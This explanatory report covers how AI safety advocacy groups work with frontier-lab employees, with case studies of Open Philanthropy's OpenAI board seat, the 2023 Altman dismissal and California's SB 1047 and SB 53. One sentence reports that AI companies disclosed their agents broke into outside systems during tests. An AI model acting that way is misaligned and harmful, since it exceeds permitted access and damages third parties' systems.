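# How AI safety advocacy groups work with employees of frontier AI labs

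## What lab engagement is and why advocacy groups do it

Lab engagement is the planned work advocacy groups do to build relationships with employees and leaders of frontier AI labs and turn those relationships into action. Frontier labs ("labs" for short) are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. Advocacy groups are nonprofits that try to change law, company conduct or public opinion. Most of those that build relationships with lab employees do so because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A few now hire staff for this work. In 2026, Encode, a US group that campaigns for AI legislation, advertised a full-time "Team Member, Lab Engagement" job on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

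Advocates worked with lab employees before lab engagement was a job title. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade to persuade elite institutions that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk that it ends or permanently cripples humanity. The money created a pipeline of people into labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government, and advocates probably know many of their present contacts from that world. Some people also do this work alone. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, the writer behind AI Lab Watch, which tracks what labs do about safety, offered confidential calls to current and prospective lab employees. The writer reasoned that labs have incentives to mislead their own staff as well as the public, so a busy employee may know less about the company's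 safety record than an outsider who follows it closely.

Lab-engagement staff work for an advocacy group, not for a lab. Many people who worry about AI risk have taken jobs at labs, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts them, along with sympathisers in government and think tanks, as players of an "inside game". These employees see the models and attend the meetings, but the company pays them and they answer to its managers. Lab-engagement staff rely on what employees choose to tell them, and they can only achieve things inside the lab through other people.

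Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are also outside the labs. They test a lab's models or examine its safety practices, usually with the lab's cooperation, and report their findings. An advocacy group doesn't need the lab's cooperation, only a willing employee, and it wants that employee to take some action.

Lab engagement is closer to the work of a union. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) used research on labour bargaining to explain why AI workers had won concessions from their employers. It also drew on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea of "voice", which means changing an objectionable situation instead of leaving it. Advocates want employees to use their voice in this sense. But a union belongs to its members and bargains for them, whereas lab-engagement staff are not elected by employees and pursue their own organisation's goals, which employees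 may not share.

### Why employees have influence

The oldest explanation is that AI researchers are scarce. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that there were too few of them and that they could "vote with their feet". Belfield defined bargaining power as the ability to make the other side worse off if the two fail to agree, and argued that highly skilled employees have it because a company that depends on them cannot easily replace them or keep operating with very few staff. In 2018, specialists with little or no industry experience could already earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Their threat to leave was also believable. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally.

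It is doubtful whether this will last. Belfield expected the supply of researchers to grow and left open whether demand would keep up. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) repeats the scarcity argument but also cites some evidence, from outside the academic literature, that large AI companies now face less resistance from workers when they take on military projects. Automation is a bigger threat. The 1,171 lab employees who signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company that needs fewer researchers loses less when one resigns, so this part of the case for lab engagement may weaken.

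Employees also learn about dangers early. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that labs have a lot of private information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and no obligation to share any of it with civil society. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) adds that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones able to identify its risks.

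Employees also have standing with their colleagues. Belfield described a community whose members went to the same few conferences, published on the same sites and shared strong norms of responsibility. In such a community, a researcher can raise a worry over lunch and be heard when a campaigner would not be. Belfield was unsure that this cohesion would last as the community grew, since newcomers would not have spent years at the same small gatherings.

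Finally, lawmakers tend to believe people who have built the technology being discussed. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs and a policy project. Such networks are most persuasive when an issue is uncertain and policymaking is at an early stage. Belfield warned that the opportunity to persuade lawmakers could narrow as AI became a partisan subject. Something like this has happened. Transformer reported that a network of political action committees, whose backers included OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

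### Four routes from a relationship to an effect

The most direct way for an advocacy group to use a relationship at a lab is to privately persuade someone who can make the decision it wants. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports AI company employees who report wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public, wanted labs to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that the group lobbied for this both publicly and privately. Anthropic moved to publish its policy, and the initiative's founder, Karl Koch, was pleased that it seemed to be doing so without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. Private lobbying may have worked, but Anthropic might equally have published the policy anyway.

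A second route is pressure from colleagues inside the company. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a US military AI programme. By Belfield's account, 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract. This victory covered only one project. In August news broke of another secret project, a censored search engine for China, and two employees complained that fighting such projects one at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

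Employees can also go public, through testimony or an open letter. William Saunders (2024) told US senators that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that the labs would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) on their own. He asked for an independent oversight body. Many outsiders were asking for the same thing, but few of them had worked at OpenAI.

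The last route is formal access, which depends on a written agreement or rule rather than one person's goodwill. *California SB 53* (2025), for example, requires large frontier developers to give employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents an anonymous internal channel for reporting grave dangers. The company must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and must present the reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law gives advocacy groups no access of their own, but a group that helps win such a rule has secured a right for employees that remains when the group's contacts change jobs.

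### Named decision-makers or employees at large

Advocates disagree about whom to approach. In November 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published a post urging more people to work on "buying time" before dangerous AI arrives. Until a few months earlier, they had steered nearly every technical person they met towards alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, took the post to mean that people would spread the word at random. He and Thomas Larsen debated this in a discussion that Akash Wasil moderated.

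Wentworth compared influencing labs to selling software to hospitals. A sensible seller lists the hospitals, works out who at each one would make the purchase, and goes to that person rather than advertising in medical magazines. At a lab, this means finding the people who in practice decide, for example, whether to publish an advance, and taking them through the reasoning until they see why a particular decision is right. Wentworth attributed 80% of the value to identifying the people and the decisions and then making contact. He warned that job titles are a poor guide, because a company's nominal leaders often do not control the decisions that matter. He said that talking to ordinary employees yields little for the effort, though not that it does harm. He also thought that alarm alone was not worth much. Elon Musk became convinced that AI was dangerous and then helped found OpenAI, which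 many in the field think made matters worse.

Larsen accepted much of this but argued for a wider approach, first because OpenAI was small. He thought it had about a hundred employees, few of them more than a step or two from the leadership, so he expected good arguments to reach the top. Much would be lost along the way, but the leadership's decisions mattered so much that even weak, indirect influence was worth having. He also doubted that an outsider could name the right decisions in advance. He had one request for the present, that labs stop publishing capability advances, but in a future crisis the relevant facts would be known inside the company. He therefore thought it better for the whole staff to reason well about risk. He imagined a junior employee who notices during a training run that a model is rapidly becoming superhuman, stops the run and takes the graph to the leadership.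 They alert DeepMind, and both companies halt.

Wentworth thought this sounded like recruiting people in the hope that they would think of something. He argued that advocates who cannot say which people should make which decisions have little reason to believe they are talking to the right people. He also argued that once an organisation grows much beyond a hundred people, its incentives outweigh what individuals want. If a team must pass a safety test before launching a product, it will learn to pass the test, even if everyone on the team is vaguely worried about catastrophe. He conceded that a company of a hundred is small enough for advocates to talk to everyone.

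Readers of the exchange said that conversations with ordinary researchers are useful practice for talking to senior people, who are harder to reach and more guarded. They also said that a clumsy pitch can confirm an employee's suspicion that people worried about AI do not know what they are talking about.

OpenAI now employs thousands of people, so Larsen's best premise no longer holds, and Wentworth's advice looks stronger for private persuasion. The advice is much less persuasive for letters and pressure from colleagues. In 2018, Google's managers had to deal with 3,000 signatures, which no single well-placed contact could have supplied. Whom a group should approach seems to depend on which of these routes it plans to take.

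### What holds employees back

Employees who help an advocacy group take a personal risk. Most are bound by confidentiality agreements, which *A Right to Warn* said stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Employees can also have money at stake. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign broad agreements to stay silent or lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Bullock and Arnold explain that the terms would have banned criticism indefinitely, even criticism based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but the law that had allowed the company to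 propose them did not change.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California, where employment is normally "at will". *Section 2922* of the California Labor Code (2024) lets either side end a job that has no fixed term by giving notice. Employees who lose their jobs after speaking up therefore have to show that speaking up was the reason, and they seldom can. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblower protection, cite a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. Fear of being fired shows in *A Right to Warn*, which all four signers still working at OpenAI signed anonymously.

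Recent law protects some reports by lab employees, but not the conversations that lab engagement consists of. SB 53 forbids developers to punish a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the danger has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the report has to go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act sets a lower threshold, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. Bullock and Arnold expected that even this bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They saw a reason for the limit, since a looser law could let a disgruntled employee give trade secrets to a competitor.

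A statute protects an employee who takes evidence of a grave danger to the attorney general, but probably none protects an employee who gives the same evidence to a friend at a nonprofit. Lab-engagement staff therefore have good reason to avoid confidential material and ask for things that employees can give more safely, such as an opinion or a signature. The groups face legal risks too. One company sent the AI Whistleblower Initiative a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, according to The Information. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed an advocate, who said publicly that the company was in effect demanding a list of everyone his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring, including former employees (Fortune, 2025).

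### What to ask of each case

Five questions make very different cases comparable:

- Who had access to the lab, and at what level?
- Through whom did they have it?
- What did they ask for?
- What changed?
- What survived when that person left or fell out of favour?

The third question is meant to catch a failure that is easy to miss. A group can keep its access for years by asking for little, and may drift towards the views of the people it set out to influence, which is known as capture. Some activists also suspect that safety work at labs mainly serves to make the companies look responsible, and this suspicion is central to the dispute between the movement's moderates and radicals.

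The cause of a change is usually harder to identify than the change itself. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, with a warning of existential risk, went viral. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. AI companies also disclosed that month that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests, so the order of events cannot show how much influence the resignation had. Attributing an outcome to a group's work requires establishing that it would not have happened otherwise, and few cases come with evidence that strong.

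The last question is a reason to prefer written rules to friendships, though rules can also be revoked. Transformer lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the successes of the inside game in government, but the Trump administration rescinded it.

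## Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat at OpenAI, 2017–2023

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that counted advanced AI among its priorities, announced that it was taking a seat on OpenAI's board (Open Philanthropy, 2017). A board seat is one of the most formal kinds of access to a lab. Directors can ask for documents and vote on who runs the organisation, and a director who leaves can be replaced by another with the same powers. Open Philanthropy was a funder, not an advocacy group, but it wanted a say in how a lab handled safety, much as lab-engagement staff do now.

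### The terms of the grant

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years, when OpenAI was a nonprofit little more than a year old. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend the money as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

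Open Philanthropy said it made the grant more for the partnership with OpenAI than for what the money would fund. It wanted to be close to any organisation in industry that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did), was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It argued that such labs could make safety research respectable and give people somewhere to do it. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also expected to learn about the field and get to know its leading researchers.

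Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and good basic research. OpenAI could easily agree to all of this, since none of it required delaying or giving up anything. At the time, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, though it expected some might arise.

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year, and a deeper one after three years, of whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. It does not appear to have published the results. By one second-hand account, an Open Philanthropy employee later said that the board seat had led to good changes but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. Her claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

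Critics soon asked what OpenAI gained from the grant. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) reasoned that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

Hoffman's premise about the money looks weaker now. OpenAI's founding donors had spoken of up to $1 billion, but KTVU's *Live updates* on a later lawsuit put Elon Musk's contribution in the early years at $38 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was substantial by comparison. Hoffman's point about endorsement holds up better, because OpenAI did cite the board as evidence of its good intentions. When Karnofsky's successor joined the board, OpenAI (2021) said the appointment advanced its "dedication to the safe and responsible deployment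 of technology". How many recruits or officials this impressed is unknown.

If the money mattered, it may also have sped OpenAI up. Defenders of the grant reply that without it, OpenAI would have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit arm a little earlier than it did in 2019. Critics think OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms and grow more slowly. Neither side has evidence to settle the question.

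### Housemates and advisers

Open Philanthropy disclosed at the end of its grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

The disclosure helped sceptical readers by warning them about the conflict of interest, but the people with the conflict still made the decision. Open Philanthropy had written that its view of OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates was "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Two of those advisers worked for one of the candidates, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether they had stood aside from this advice. It also counted the "informal relationships" between its staff and OpenAI's as a benefit, because they would help the organisations talk to each other. Those relationships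 were also a reason to doubt its judgement in making the grant.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the funder stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI announcement, and removed most of the old ones. It thought some of them had intruded needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand a grant, including the one about OpenAI. The privacy concern is reasonable, since few people want a funder's website to list their housemates, but the policy let the funder decide which of its own conflicts to disclose.

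### What the directors knew

The board seat outlasted the three years of funding. According to Wikipedia's *Helen Toner*, Karnofsky invited Toner, an AI policy researcher, to replace him in 2021. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, and her employer in 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, had started with a $55 million Open Philanthropy grant.

The board seat formally carried a lot of power, because the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm. How much the directors knew became public mainly through a lawsuit by Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the court never ruled on whether the directors' complaints were justified. The directors' testimony is still the best first-hand evidence,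 though they had their own conduct to defend.

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. This did not surprise her, since she was used to the board not being told things. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018, said the nonprofit structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. By 2023, she testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sam Altman, the CEO, replied that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

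The directors got their most detailed information from two executives. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He used a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and he didn't send the memo to Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions go away. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

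No executive would have sent such a memo to a grantmaker with no vote, so the board seat brought information that friendship alone would not have. But the directors got it only because two insiders chose to speak, and some of it was hearsay. Sutskever had repeated Murati's account of why Altman left his previous job at the start-up investor Y Combinator, but had not checked it with the colleague who told her. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

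### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left the board earlier in 2023, reducing it to six. On 16 November four of the six signed a document dismissing Altman: Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. If an ally of Altman had held Toner's seat, the board would have split three to three and Altman would probably have kept his job. Toner's part in the dismissal is the best evidence that the seat Open Philanthropy obtained in 2017 carried real authority.

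The directors acted almost alone. They did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side first or consult Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, according to trial coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI* (Field and Lopatto, 2026). They told the public little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Altman's supporters moved faster. McCauley said she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed.

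The directors did not immediately give in to the threat. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a text in which Murati told Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits". But Altman was chief executive again five days after the firing. Musk's lawyer later questioned Altman about his conditions for returning, which California Insider describes as replacing the old board with a new one vetted with Nadella's approval. Toner and McCauley left the board, and of the four directors who had voted against Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. In March 2024 an outside law firm's investigation concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

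### Why the vote did not hold

The simplest explanation is that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but had not won the support of the employees who would have to work for his replacement. Those employees had nearly all the bargaining power, in Belfield's sense. Microsoft's offer meant they could leave together and lose little, while the board would have been left with a company that had almost no staff.

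The signatures are a poor guide to what employees thought of Altman, though. Investors were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his removal put that sale at risk. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Each new signature gave the remaining employees less reason to hold out. Even someone who agreed with the board could sign because they preferred a damaged OpenAI to losing the company altogether.

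Toner put much of the blame for the directors' failure to win over the staff on Murati, who became interim chief executive. By Toner's account, Murati would not tell her team that her own complaints had helped bring about the firing. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "she didn't realize ..." Murati has said that her concerns were entirely about management, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not worked quickly to bring Altman back. Toner had an interest in blaming someone else, but some employees would plausibly have hesitated if they had known where the evidence came from.

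The board's secrecy made it much harder to persuade employees. The directors feared that Altman would stop them if he found out, so they could hardly sound out employees about removing him. After the firing, they still told the staff very little. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters".

Distance may also have hurt them. Karnofsky had planned weekly visits to an office in his own city. Sutskever recalled that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, did not attend every board meeting in person and had spoken to him "not too frequently" in 2023. If he was right, Toner inherited Karnofsky's vote but not any familiarity he had built with the staff. How often Karnofsky visited is not public, and a little more time with the staff probably would not have outweighed a share sale.

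There was also a disagreement that more contact would not have resolved. Sutskever recalled that, at a meeting after the firing, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. A director of a charity can defend that position, because her duty is to the mission. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. But employees whose jobs and savings depended on the company had good reason to be alarmed.

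The failed dismissal left safety advocates in a weaker position. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved both her team, which worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. Nobody can show that a board with Toner on it would have saved the teams, since that board had often not known what the company was doing, but advocates no longer had a seat from which to object.

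### When the ties led to a rival

By 2023, the relationships Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017 connected it to a competitor of OpenAI, the lab it had funded. Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, and she and her brother Dario had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Readers could not have learned this from the 2017 page, which described the relationships as they stood when it was written.

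In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. He considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. In the days after Altman's firing, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Toner testified that she thought this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

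Sutskever and Toner have given conflicting accounts of the merger talks with Anthropic. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that Sutskever said Anthropic was at first excited by the idea. Sutskever also said that Toner had suggested the merger and that the other directors were much more supportive of it than he was. Toner denied both claims in a public post, which the Marketing AI Institute quotes. The talks soon collapsed.

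In Sutskever's deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI asked whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Karnofsky, whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and whether Amodei and her brother were at Anthropic. The public evidence suggests that these connections did not affect the vote, since the complaints that set off the firing came from two OpenAI executives. Toner had no family tie to Anthropic. But a director in her position has to persuade others that she is acting for the mission alone, and connections like these make that harder even when everyone knows about them.

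Recusal takes the decision away from the person with the conflict. Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and later led AI safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests labs' models. He remained a government adviser after joining the board, and Financial News (2026) reported that he would stand aside from government work related to OpenAI, including evaluations of its models. The same article mentions suspicions that AI companies recruit people from government to influence regulation. Recusal from work related to OpenAI does little to address those suspicions, because an adviser can still shape rules that apply to all labs.

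Christiano's position differs from Karnofsky's. According to the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit's name since a restructuring), he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, including the company.

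Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This disclaimer partly answers Hoffman's earlier complaint about endorsement, though OpenAI still benefits from Christiano's reputation. Given the testimony about ChatGPT, an obvious early test of the new seat is whether the committee hears of major launches before the public does.

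## Employee testimony in California's AI bills, 2024–2025

On 4 June 2024, just over six months after OpenAI's directors failed to remove Altman, a group of current and former lab employees made their worries public in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They knew the labs and had some credibility outside them, but they had no vote on who ran a company. In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that granted part of what they had asked for.

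### A letter to the companies

Eleven of the letter's 13 signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and eight had already left their lab. Seven gave their names, but of those only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at a lab. All six anonymous signers were from OpenAI. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The dispute over the silence clauses in OpenAI's exit agreements had broken out a few weeks earlier. AIWI, as the AI Whistleblower Initiative is known, cites a post on the forum LessWrong for the claim that the agreements already bound more than 500 former employees. That figure is second-hand, and OpenAI had by then promised not to enforce the terms. But a promise of that kind is only as good as the company's word, and the signers wanted a standing commitment. They asked every lab to agree to four things:

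- It would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- It would let staff raise concerns with the public too, provided they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

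The fourth request went furthest. The signers wanted employees to be free to go public if their lab lacked an adequate anonymous process, but conceded that employees should use such a process first once a lab had one. This gave labs that disliked leaks a reason to build a process that employees would trust.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by directors and safety staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Both were internal, and the signers also wanted a way to raise concerns with people outside the company.

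The journalist Casey Newton objected in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the group had alleged very little. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its organisers, had made a single specific complaint to the New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Newton thought that people who sign such letters fail to connect their fears to particular products and decisions, though he noted that their agreements with OpenAI might forbid them to say more. Readers could not tell whether the signers had little to report or were not free to report it. The best remedy is a channel through which employees can safely give details to someone with the authority to check them.

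### SB 1047 and its 120 signatures

Two weeks after *A Right to Warn* came out, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted three paragraphs of it at the start of *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The letter's signers had asked companies for voluntary commitments and had not mentioned any bill. The committee took their complaint that labs have only weak obligations to share what they know as a reason to strengthen those obligations by law. The letter did not prompt the bill, which the state Senate had already passed by 32 votes to 1 in May, but it gave the bill's supporters an argument from inside the industry.

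The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (later renamed Encode) sponsored SB 1047. In California, sponsoring a bill involves more than endorsing it. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that sponsors can be in the room when legislators settle a bill's details, and that advocates in other states rarely can.

The June version covered models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times as many as any model at the time. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Employees could report violations to the state attorney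 general, who could publish a complaint if that served the public interest. Legislators amended the bill further before passing it that summer.

California already had a law, the Silenced No More Act, that lets workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Ifeoma Ozoma, a former technology employee, cosponsored the act (The Markup, 2024).

By September the bill was on Newsom's desk. OpenAI, the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco opposed it, and OpenAI said it would slow innovation. On 9 September a group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put their number at "around 120". The signers included Hinton, who had worked at Google, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's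 Superalignment team, and Rob Keele, head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for labs to test for them. The second point was more useful to legislators, because companies were warning that the bill would burden them and people who had worked at those companies said the tests were practical.

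Roughly nine times as many people signed this statement as had signed *A Right to Warn*, and a July 2026 statement drew nearly ten times as many as this one (Fortune, 2026). Endorsing a public bill is a much smaller step than accusing an employer, and signing did not require anyone to reveal confidential information. Axios did not say how many of the 120 still worked at a lab, which matters because former employees risk less by signing. It also did not say who organised the statement. The bill's sponsors are obvious candidates, but without evidence that they gathered the names, the statement can't count as a result of their contacts at the labs.

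Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, he objected that the bill regulated large models regardless of their use and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". The objection was about which systems the bill covered, and did not address whistleblowers or the employees' claim that the tests were feasible.

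### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the former judge Tino Cuéllar. They recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, which became the core of Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 as well.

SB 53 began with its whistleblower provisions. The California Senate passed the bill in May 2025 by 37 votes to 0, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) still listed the bill's subject as whistleblowers, foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. Wiener then added duties for large developers, and opposition to the bill appeared. The Assembly passed the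 longer bill by 45 to 7, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8.

These votes are consistent with LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which observes that whistleblower protection has been less controversial than one might expect, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. But The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing such protections because they could expose trade secrets. Both accounts may be right, since a company can dislike a provision without wanting to be seen fighting it. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom recommending that California avoid duplicating requirements in similar democracies, and pointed to the European code of practice it intended to sign. Revanur said OpenAI had dropped its formal opposition to SB 53 by then but was still lobbying against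 it.

SB 53 asks much less of companies than SB 1047 did:

| | SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | SB 53 (as signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Compulsory from 2028 | Not compulsory; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
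| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of the model's development cost (excluding labour), then up to 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

A first violation involving the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered could have cost about $10 million. Revanur said the sponsors had to negotiate away an audit requirement that she thought was central to SB 53 as well. She considered the law's coverage of internal deployment, meaning a lab's own use of a model it may not have released, a win for advocates over industry resistance. She described the result as a secure channel for lab employees to warn the state about such models. Under the law, however, it is large developers that must summarize any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summaries to the state's Office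 of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Employees can report separately to the attorney general.

### Did the vetoed bill make the second one possible?

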